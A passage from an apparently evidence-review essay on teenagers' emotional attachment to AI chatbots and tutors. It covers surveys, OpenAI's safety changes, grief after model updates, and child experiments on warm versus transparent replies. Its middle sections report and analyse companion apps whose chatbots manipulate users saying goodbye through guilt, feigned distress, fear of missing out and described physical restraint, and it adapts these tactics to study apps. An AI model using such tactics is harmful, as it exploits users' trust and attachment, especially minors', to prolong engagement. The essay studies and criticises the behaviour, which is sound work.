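Many of the accounts describe real help. One writer tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how he felt. Several found it easier to describe panic or painful memories through a fictional scene than to tell somebody directly. Others wrote about losing sleep, neglecting schoolwork and seeing people less. One kept choosing the chatbot over revision when exams were close. A school that watched only grades would have missed another pupil, who did well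 in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

Namvarpour and colleagues explain these bonds by perceived reciprocity, the sense that the chatbot is giving something back. They trace it to three sources:

- Contingent communication means that the reply fits what this user has just written, at the moment she needs an answer. A character in a novel can be just as sympathetic but cannot reply to her.
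- Relational continuity means that past conversations seem to carry over, so that user and chatbot appear to share a history.
- Perceived subjectivity means that a stable name, manner and set of apparent feelings make it seem that somebody is there.

The researchers offer this as a way of looking at the accounts. They have not tested whether perceived reciprocity causes dependence.

The same three sources help explain why leaving was hard. Some writers felt guilty because their chatbot seemed to have feelings they could hurt. One felt disloyal for pursuing somebody at school, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real, which casts doubt on whether a reminder such as "I am an AI" would prevent attachment. Some characters also acted upset when users said they would be away, a tactic that several companion apps use when people say goodbye.

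Users' history with a chatbot made it hard to switch to another. One writer could rebuild a character on another service but expected it to feel like somebody else. Others copied old conversations into new accounts, or kept re-entering details the chatbot had not retained. When companies changed a model, some users grieved as if someone had died. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, so the company was earning money from a bond the user could not easily break.

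Age limits also upset some of the young people they were meant to protect. Several writers accepted that companies should block sexual material for minors, but objected to losing the comfort and creative play too. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were under age. A sudden ban can therefore cause some of the distress it aims to prevent, which is a reason to give young users notice and another source of support.

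### Do chatbots make students unhappy, or do unhappy students use chatbots?

Surveys cover far more young people than Reddit does, including those who never post. Langreo (2026) reported in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, a November Education Week article, that some student uses of AI are linked to worse mental health and well-being. An Ontario study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August had found the same pattern. According to 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *把AI當「心事顧問」？*, the researchers surveyed nearly 40,000 pupils in grades 4 to 12, and more than 21% had asked AI for emotional support or for advice about friends and family. These pupils were almost twice as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of emotional distress.

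Chatbot users could be more distressed than other pupils even if chatbots had no effect on distress. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pupils are distressed for reasons unrelated to AI, and 36% of them turn to a chatbot for support, compared with 18% of the other 800. That makes 72 distressed users and 144 other users, together 21.6% of all the pupils. One in three users is distressed, about twice the rate among non-users (128 of 784, or about one in six).

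Loneliness could also cause both the distress and the use of chatbots, and the Ontario researchers partly addressed this. Pupils who sought support from AI were more likely to feel lonely or to feel that they did not matter to others. The association with distress remained when the researchers took both feelings into account. It was also stronger among girls, gender-diverse pupils, and Black, Indigenous and other minority pupils. Even so, researchers cannot determine from a single survey whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

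British surveys have found similar results, with the same limitation. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) covers a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest well-being were more likely to use chatbots for such help. Cedar News' *One in four Bath students turned to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that more than a third of students with very low well-being did so, but that only 9.1% of the students invited took part. If students who already use chatbots for mental health help were more likely to respond, the one-in-four figure is too high.

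The figure is much lower among younger people in England. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed had used a chatbot for mental-health support, with markedly higher use among marginalized and vulnerable young people. Ontario's 21% also includes pupils who asked for advice about a friend, which many of them would hardly call mental-health support. The English adolescents mostly used chatbots alongside other kinds of help rather than in place of them. If that holds more widely, many distressed pupils are trying every kind of help they can find, including chatbots.

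### When reliance becomes overreliance

A pupil who talks to a chatbot after a bad day is relying on it, but that alone is not worrying. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing feelings. They call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's ability to make her own decisions. They record harm separately, so that researchers don't count every sign of overreliance as harm. Their definitions are more precise than those in the surveys, which mostly ask whether someone has ever used a chatbot for support.

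To test the distinction, the researchers studied chat histories that Character.AI and Replika users had donated. They set aside 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because users may not feel the despair they write for a character. Five people annotated the remaining 114 conversations, which came from 110 adults. They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%), but these behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The annotators saw signs of harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

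Most of the conversations with a warning sign showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies should respond to signs that recur and combine, not to a single message. Open-source language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well, so a company could look for such patterns automatically. However, the harm figure may miss some harm, because a transcript contains only what the user typed, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it. The users were also adults who had volunteered their chats, so the percentages cannot be applied to pupils.

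A school could still use the distinction. A pupil who asks a chatbot how to apologize to a friend, and then apologizes, has relied on it to reconnect with the friend. But if she asks it every evening whether her friends really like her, and stops asking them, the chatbot has started to replace them.

### How a task becomes a relationship

Together, the complaint and the research suggest a sequence that begins with homework help. The order is a hypothesis, because none of these studies followed pupils from their first homework question onwards. Most pupils who use chatbots for homework probably never get far into the sequence.

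The shift from homework help to company begins with availability. A pupil stuck on a quadratic equation at eleven at night cannot ring her teacher, and her friends may be asleep. The chatbot answers at once, that night and the next, and she gets into the habit of turning to it first, before she has told it anything personal. Several teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study valued not having to wait for an appointment or for an adult's permission.

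The chatbot also affirms her by telling her that the question was a good one and that many people find this hard. Some of that is ordinary good teaching, but a chatbot that approves of everything gives her approval she can't count on from classmates. One of the Reddit writers got most of what they wanted from a chatbot, and then found that real people had a harder time meeting their expectations.

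Then she tells it something personal, perhaps only that she cannot concentrate because her parents are arguing. Confiding in a chatbot is less likely to embarrass her than confiding in a person, because nobody is there to look shocked or repeat it at school. If the reply is kind, she has a reason to tell it more. Experiments that Namvarpour and colleagues review suggest that people also disclose more when a chatbot appears to share feelings of its own, so a tutor that claimed to know how she felt could lead her to confide more quickly.

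The chatbot's memory connects these conversations. When it asks the next day how things are at home, the student doesn't have to explain her situation again, and everyone else seems slow by comparison. Each thing she confides improves the next reply, which encourages her to confide more. Leaving also becomes harder, because another chatbot would know nothing about her.

Each of these features also has a good use in teaching. A tutor should remember that a pupil keeps losing minus signs, but it does not need to bring up her parents' arguments. Restricting the conversation to schoolwork may not be enough, because non-personal conversation was possibly linked to dependence among heavy users in the ChatGPT trial.

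### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, ABC7 Chicago reported Altman's statement that OpenAI believed less than 1% of its users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 1% would have been seven million people.

OpenAI published a more exact estimate that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company defines emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations, which resembles the overreliance that Nguyen and colleagues describe. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

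The same report described a new version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to respond better to such users and to encourage their connections with other people. It gave three measurements of how often the replies fell short of what the company wanted:

| What OpenAI compared | Result for conversations involving emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Everyday use, before and after the update | About 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
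| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 42% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
| Automated tests on difficult conversations, new GPT-5 against the previous GPT-5 | 97% satisfactory, up from 50% |

The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in all three comparisons. Its size is less certain. The clinicians found a much smaller change than the figure for everyday use suggests, though they were comparing different models on harder material. OpenAI also decided for itself which replies counted as satisfactory. The measurements cover only what the chatbot wrote, so they do not show whether anyone became less dependent on it, and OpenAI did not report separate results for teenagers. The company did add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its later models.

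OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and can switch off its memory, which addresses two of the features that the Raines blame. The controls work only if the family sets them up, and the teenager can unlink the account, though the parent then receives a notice. In January 2026 the company began estimating from users' behaviour which accounts belong to minors and applying its protections for teenagers to those accounts by default. This also covers minors whose parents have not set up the controls, but adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to prove their age. One writer in the Reddit study stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan.

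In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI added that it had begun testing its models on long simulated conversations about mental health. Such conversations are closer to how attachment develops than single replies are, but the company gave no results. It also planned to let adults name a trusted person to alert if they seem to need support, as parents already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. These alerts are meant for crises, so a pupil who spends every evening with ChatGPT and sees less of her friends may never trigger one.

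## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some teenagers on Reddit described chatbot characters that acted upset when the teenagers said they would be away. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when conversations last longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often popular companion apps resist a goodbye and whether resisting keeps people talking.

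### How the apps replied

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app that pressures people to stay when they say goodbye would most often pressure its most engaged users.

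They then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the user. It started a casual conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a farewell picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They recorded the chatbot's next reply and repeated this 200 times for each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two coders read all 1,200 replies, agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative, and sorted those into six tactics:

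- Premature exit (34.2% of the manipulative replies): the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21.1%): it implies that her leaving will hurt it.
- Emotional pressure to respond (19.8%): it presses her with questions so that she has to answer.
- Fear of missing out (15.5%): it hints at something she will get if she stays, such as a selfie it has just taken.
- Physical or coercive restraint (13.4%): it describes holding her back, or implies that she needs its permission to go.
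- Ignoring the goodbye (3.2%): it carries on as if she had not sent one.

These shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have combined tactics.

The share of replies that were manipulative was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps excluding Flourish, and the average for all six is 31.2%.

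Later summaries have blurred this count. In the May 2026 paper on attachment, De Freitas writes that an audit of five major platforms found the tactics on all of them, and HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* repeats the claim. A note in the 2026 paper's own reference list gives the correct count, five out of six. The sixth app matters because it shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so its maker had less to gain from longer conversations. (De Freitas also co-wrote the trial in which Flourish slightly reduced students' loneliness.)

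The word "tactic" suggests that somebody planned these replies, but De Freitas and colleagues could not establish whether they come from the companies' instructions, from training or from something else. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so a reply in which a vampire grabs the user by the wrist may reflect what a fan wrote. But abuse of trust also includes keeping a feature after learning what it does, and operators have had access to the audit since August 2025.

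### What the replies did to people

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell and randomly received one of six replies. One was a friendly goodbye, and each of the other five used a different tactic from the audit, leaving out only the tactic of ignoring the farewell. Participants could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a two-line exchange with a fictional companion app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

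| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's summary reports up to 14 times more engagement. That figure is accurate for messages, but the baseline was close to zero because most people who got a neutral goodbye sent no further messages. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

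Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, partly explained why people kept replying. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick, annoyed reply and leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, 75.4% of participants repeated that they wanted to go and 42.8% answered politely, with some doing both. After the chatbot described grabbing one participant by the arm, that participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

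Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made readers more likely to say they would abandon the app. Appeals to fear of missing out did not, although they kept people in the conversation longest. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore remove the other three tactics and keep the most effective one.

The experiment probably overstates how much of this is manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user had finished her book, might also have drawn a message or two, but the researchers did not test one. Participants were also leaving because a timer prompted them to, not because they had somewhere else to be. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen,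 so it works without an established bond. None of these experiments included teenagers, whom De Freitas and colleagues call a priority for future research.

### Attachment and the urge to give care

Regular users know their companion far better than those participants knew Jessie. De Freitas explains their behaviour with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and the people who look after them. The 2026 paper argues that users of companion apps show all four markers of attachment:

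- Seeking closeness: in interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked or made it part of going to bed.
- Distress at separation: users have grieved after companies changed their companions.
- A safe haven: in experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did.
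- A secure base, meaning the confidence to go out and do things: students who used a well-being companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university.

The paper's newer idea is that a chatbot that claims to be lonely can set off a user's urge to comfort someone in distress, as well as her own need for comfort. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone who needs her. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture, and suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) had already proposed, also as a hypothesis for others to test, that companions could do harm by making users protective of them.

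De Freitas derives two predictions from this account but doesn't test them. First, a companion's feigned distress should keep people talking longer if experimenters have strengthened their attachment to it, for instance by personalizing it or having the two share personal things with each other. Second, feeling responsible for the chatbot should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers control for how much those users turn to it for comfort.

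There is little evidence for the caregiving account so far. In the Jessie experiment, the reply most clearly designed to arouse care was "I exist solely for you", and it kept people chatting for the shortest time of the five. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement. The researchers had expected this because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes earlier. An experiment with attached users would therefore be informative. For now, the best support comes from personal testimony, such as that of the teenagers who felt they would hurt their chatbot by leaving.

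### Attachment, addiction or neither

Other researchers call the problem addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish people who escape into role-play, people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people who cannot stop asking it questions. According to Neuroscience News, they compared users' stories with the standard signs of behavioural addiction, such as conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. They also blame design choices such as messages that guilt-trip people who try to delete their accounts. The third type is especially relevant to schools, because a pupil could develop it with a tutor that showed no feelings.

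Several reviews have found the evidence too weak for either label. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that existing studies do not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder, though it too relies mainly on attachment theory. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of reliance on chatbots as weaker evidence and the other 6 as moderate. Yan selected and graded the studies alone and did not keep full search records, so another reviewer might have graded some differently.

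Much of the confusion comes from measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* examined eight studies of emotional dependence on AI and found that only three measured it as a relationship. The other five used questionnaires or concepts from addiction research, despite studying something closer to attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* says that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a useful tool, as the scale in the ChatGPT trial could.

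The dispute doesn't affect whether a chatbot should plead with people to stay. The pleas in the audit prolonged conversations with people who were strangers to the chatbot, neither attached nor addicted to it, and most of those who replied said again that they wanted to leave. A tutoring company can ban such pleas without waiting for psychologists to agree on a diagnosis.

The choice of label matters more when an adult has to help a pupil who already relies heavily on a chatbot. A teacher who thinks of her as addicted would naturally cut her off or limit her hours. If the teacher thinks of her as attached, it makes more sense to find out what comfort she gets from the chatbot and who else could provide it, since taking it away abruptly could itself cause distress. The evidence doesn't firmly support either approach. It would be sensible to start with what is going wrong, such as lost sleep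 or dropped friends, and to avoid telling a fourteen-year-old that she has a disorder nobody has established. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, takes a similar view. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, but sees a problem if the person repeatedly struggles to adapt when that bond has to change.

Calling the problem addiction also affects design by suggesting time limits and less availability. De Freitas would keep the constant availability and warmth, and remove feigned distress, guilt and sudden changes. De Freitas's approach keeps more of what is useful in a tutor, but it would do little for a pupil who keeps asking questions until two in the morning.

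### When a company changes the companion

Companies can also end a relationship that the user wanted to keep. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, and chatbots that had taken part in it began replying "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

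The researchers explain this as identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person mostly by character and morality, so a partner who suddenly turns cold can seem to have been replaced. On this view, a company could cause grief just by making a chatbot less affectionate, even if it removed no features.

An expanded version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, also covered OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. As De Freitas summarizes it, both changes provoked anger and sadness on Reddit, but the reaction to Replika's was stronger, with more posts about having lost the companion entirely. In both communities, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure more often showed signs of poor mental health and more often pleaded for the old version. In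 response to the backlash, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). So people also grieve for general-purpose chatbots, although it seems that fewer do, or that they grieve less.

Comparing posts before and after an event has a weakness, because upset people have more reason to post. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness but covers many more events. It identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company removed, restricted or changed an AI companion. For 19 of these, it analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, and used unrelated communities, such as one about films, to allow for general shifts in mood. Language expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as the changes took effect.

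Software made these measurements from the wording of posts, so they are not diagnoses. A program that works from short phrases may classify a post saying that a company has killed somebody's companion as a sign of crisis. The increases were larger when the change cut off something the relationship depended on, and several measures were worse when the company gave users no practical help. With only 19 events to compare, the researchers can't separate these influences with much confidence.

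Companies gave users no adequate warning in 20 of the 30 cases, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. Safety or legal compliance was the most common reason for the changes, so changes meant to protect users often upset them.

One of the affected products, Moxie, was close to a tutor. It was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round failed. Embodied warned families in advance and released software, OpenMoxie, meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. Still, a study that Do and colleagues cite found that the shutdown placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families.

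A school that replaces a chatbot tutor should therefore expect that most pupils won't mind much and a few will be upset, probably the ones who had confided in it. In an experiment that Do and colleagues describe, people felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending a conversation with an AI, and the warning especially helped those who were most attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recommends winding the chatbot down gradually, letting users export and read their conversations, and explaining clearly whether the change is permanent. Its most useful idea for schools is that users should leave with skills they can use with other people.

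Schools also have an advantage over companion companies, because courses end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that might make companions harmful. A school can tell pupils in September that the tutor will help them until the exams in June, and then switch tutors in the summer rather than halfway through a topic. It can give the new tutor a record of the problems each pupil has solved and the mistakes they often make, so pupils don't have to start again. Pupils will also have less to mourn if the old tutor never claimed to be fond of them. If a fault makes the old tutor dangerous, the school may have to remove it overnight. A teacher should then explain why and check on the pupils who used it most.

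### The same tactics in a study app

The audit did not include study apps, but each tactic has an obvious equivalent in them. By definition, the operator abuses trust only if it uses the learner's reliance for an end that is not hers and that she would reject if she saw it clearly.

| Tactic | In a study app | Is it abuse of trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "Stopping already? You were just getting good at this!" | Yes, if she has finished her work and the aim is a longer session. No, if the tutor reminds her that she planned ten more questions. |
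| Emotional neglect | "I was sad when you missed our session yesterday." | Yes, if the aim is to bring her back for the company's benefit. It is deceptive whatever the aim. |
| Emotional pressure to respond | A new question after she says goodbye, followed by a demand to know why she is going | Yes, if the question is there to hold her. An unfinished problem can wait until next time. |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, there's one trick that could save your grade." | Yes, if the tutor holds back the tip to keep her online. |
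| Physical or coercive restraint | "You can't leave until you get this right." | Yes, if the company invented the rule to prolong use. No, if her teacher openly set the task for a lesson. |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The next exercise appears as if she had said nothing | Not if it is a fault. It becomes abuse if the company finds out and keeps it because sessions are longer. |

Guilt over a missed session is the hardest case, because the pupil may really need to practise. Suppose a chatbot tutor tells a pupil it was sad that she missed a session, and she feels bad and revises for Friday's test. If the operator wanted only to help her pass, the message served her own goal and does not strictly count as abuse. But it works by making her believe something false, and it teaches her that missing practice hurts somebody's feelings. "You missed Tuesday's practice, and the test is on Friday" gives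 her a better reason to return. The operator's aim often becomes clear after the test, since sad messages that continue through the summer holidays were probably not meant to help her pass it.

A teacher who ends a lesson with a puzzle also uses curiosity, and pupils rarely resent it. But they can leave and think about the puzzle, whereas the tutor in the table requires them to stay for an answer. People in the experiments hardly objected to this tactic, so an operator can't rely on pupils to report it. To look for it before buying a tutor, a school could repeat the audit by holding a few hundred short conversations about schoolwork, saying goodbye in each, and reading the replies.

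## An experiment with 284 adolescents on friendly and plain chatbot replies

A chatbot tutor's phrase such as "I'm always here to listen" is harder to judge than a plea for the pupil to stay, because it may comfort a pupil who has had a bad day. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how children aged 11 to 15 react to phrases like this. They compared a relational style, in which the chatbot speaks in the first person and expresses care and commitment, with a transparent style, in which it is supportive but says plainly that it has no feelings.

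The researchers recruited 284 pairs of parents and children in the United States through an online research platform. The children were just under 13 on average. Of the children, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% a companion app. Parents and children each read two short conversations, in random order, and rated the chatbot after each one. Then the children chose which chatbot they would rather talk to, and the parents chose one for their child.

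### Two replies to the same complaint

In both conversations, a pupil complains that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. The researchers had GPT-4.5 write one conversation with an AI that acts like a best friend and one with a caring assistant that is open about having no real emotions. The conversations are 175 and 179 words long, and both end with the pupil planning to speak to her group.

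Halfway through each, the pupil says that the others would not listen. The two replies to that message differ in several ways:

| Cue | Relational reply | Transparent reply |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Uses "I" | Avoids "I" |
| Claimed feeling | Says that it cares | Claims none |
| Commitment | Promises to listen at any time | Promises nothing |
| Sympathy | Calls the situation frustrating | Offers none here, though it does elsewhere |
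| Explanation | Gives none | Says that groups can overlook good ideas without meaning to |
| Advice | Gives none yet | Suggests telling the group how she feels, and mentions unnamed research |

The transparent chatbot says only once, in its first reply, that AI has no feelings. The relational chatbot goes on to say that it is proud of the pupil and will support her whatever happens.

Kim and colleagues wanted to vary the style and keep the advice the same, but the table shows that the content differs too. The pupil's lines also differ. She says her day was "awful" in one conversation and "wasn't good" in the other, and she thanks only the relational chatbot. Children may have liked that chatbot better partly because the pupil seemed grateful to it.

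### What the children and parents thought

The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The gaps in standard deviations below are each difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap in standard deviations | Reported P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (anthropomorphism) | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
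| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 | Below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 | 0.015 |

A few friendly phrases therefore made children feel noticeably closer to a chatbot they had never used. Boys rated the relational chatbot a little higher than girls did on all five measures. The children's age made no clear difference to how human it seemed.

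Most children also preferred the relational chatbot. Among those who wanted to talk to at least one of the two, 66.8% preferred it, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 children did not want to talk to either, almost as many as the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one.

Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% still chose the relational chatbot for their child, and 28.8% chose the transparent one. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference between parents and children. The parents' answer sheet called one chatbot the friendly "best-friend" and the other the honest "helper", while the children's sheet called them only A and B. Some parents may have been reluctant to reject the one labelled honest.

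### Were the plain replies equally helpful?

Kim and colleagues recommend transparency partly because they conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, but their figures do not support that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, a tutor could drop its friendly phrases without losing anything that matters for learning.

The P value of 0.082 means only that Kim and colleagues did not clearly detect a difference in helpfulness. To show that the two replies were equally helpful, they would have had to decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible and then show that the real gap was smaller, which they did not do. The gap they found in helpfulness, 0.41 points, is also larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust, which they count as a real difference.

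The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check of whether the gap in helpfulness is statistically significant. Every child rated both chatbots, so the simplest test uses the difference between each child's two ratings. With about 280 children, the gap would be significant (a t value above 3) however closely the two sets of ratings were related.

The main analysis may have given a different result because Kim and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. Such adjustments can mislead when comparing two ratings from the same person, unless researchers first centre each characteristic by subtracting its average. Without that step, an analysis that adjusts for age tests how a child aged zero would rate the two chatbots. Schneider, Avivi-Reich and Mozuraitis (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)*, warned that omitting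 it distorts such comparisons and can hide real differences. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they centred their data, so this explanation is only a possibility.

The supplementary results show how much the findings depend on which characteristics the analysis adjusts for. The researchers repeated the analysis seven times, each time adding one more characteristic, such as how often the child used ChatGPT. The relational chatbot came out as significantly more helpful in four of the seven analyses. In the other three, neither the result for helpfulness nor the result for trust was significant, which is another reason not to treat one as real and the other as absent.

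Children rated the transparent chatbot as somewhat less helpful and much less close, though its helpfulness score was still good, at 3.88 out of 5. They were rating how helpful the replies sounded, but the experiment didn't measure whether either conversation would help a child deal with her group. The transparent chatbot's advice was arguably more specific.

### Which children preferred the friendly chatbot

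The study's most quoted finding is that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable children. The researchers used standard questionnaires on which a reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Children who preferred the relational chatbot scored 46.6 for the quality of their family relationships, against 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

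These differences matter, but "vulnerable" is a strong word for the larger group, whose anxiety score of 51.3 is almost exactly average. The 35 or so children who preferred the transparent chatbot are the ones who stand out, because they were unusually calm. If a school treated a preference for the friendly tutor as a warning sign, it would flag two-thirds of its pupils.

The scores for family life and friendships also came from the parents, although the paper sometimes describes them as the children's own reports. The difference in stress became borderline or disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the children's use of AI or their diagnoses.

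Even if lonelier children do like the relational style more, the experiment did not test how using such a chatbot would affect them. The children read somebody else's conversation in a survey that took about 15 minutes. They did not confide in a chatbot themselves or return to one the next day. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly show emotional reliance. Preferring a warm chatbot doesn't mean becoming dependent on it, and in the four-week ChatGPT trial, the engaging voice did not make adults more dependent than the neutral one.

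Children with few people to talk to still deserve attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. As with the surveys of pupils, unhappiness may have led people to the chatbot.

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

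The transparent chatbot was both less warm and more open about being a machine, so Kim and colleagues cannot tell which difference made children feel less close to it. Earlier experiments with robots come closer to separating the two effects.

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 play with a small humanoid robot called Nao for about 12 minutes. It chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An adult sitting beside it interrupted 14 times. For half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked, for example that it could say only what somebody had put into its computer. The other half heard unrelated facts, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said exactly the same things to everyone, so its warmth did not vary.

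Children who heard the explanations anthropomorphized the robot much less, averaging 1.60 on one five-point measure compared with 3.53 among the others. They also trusted it less (3.89 compared with 4.33). But they felt almost as close to it (3.75 compared with 3.89, not a significant difference), so children can apparently accept that a robot has no feelings and still like it.

The effect seems to have depended on what the adult talked about. van Straten and colleagues review three earlier studies in which adults told or showed children that a robot was a machine, with little or no effect on how the children saw it. They attribute this to children thinking that something can be built and still have a mind. A child who hears "this is a machine" may therefore still believe that the machine is fond of her. If so, a chatbot that says "I am an AI" makes a weaker disclosure than one that says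 "I don't have feelings".

Later experiments by members of the same group gave mixed results. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of the 168 children in the study see that a person was controlling the robot. Those children thought it less independent and less human than the others did, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot told children aged 8 to 10 that it was a machine and lacked human mental abilities. Those children felt less close to it and trusted it less. They also saw it as less human, which helped to explain both changes.

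The 2020 team deliberately did not let the robot explain itself, because they thought children would find an adult more credible and that a robot describing its own lack of self-awareness would seem self-aware. The transparent chatbot in the newer experiment has a similar problem, since it says that AI does not experience feelings but that "it knows" being ignored can be upsetting.

These children were younger than those in the chatbot study, and each met a scripted robot only once. But the experiments weaken the argument that a tutor has to seem human for children to like it. In *Children and robots future friends* (2021), a University of Amsterdam article on her thesis, van Straten concludes that children might benefit from a bond with a robot without being deceived about what it is.

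### Whether reminders can backfire

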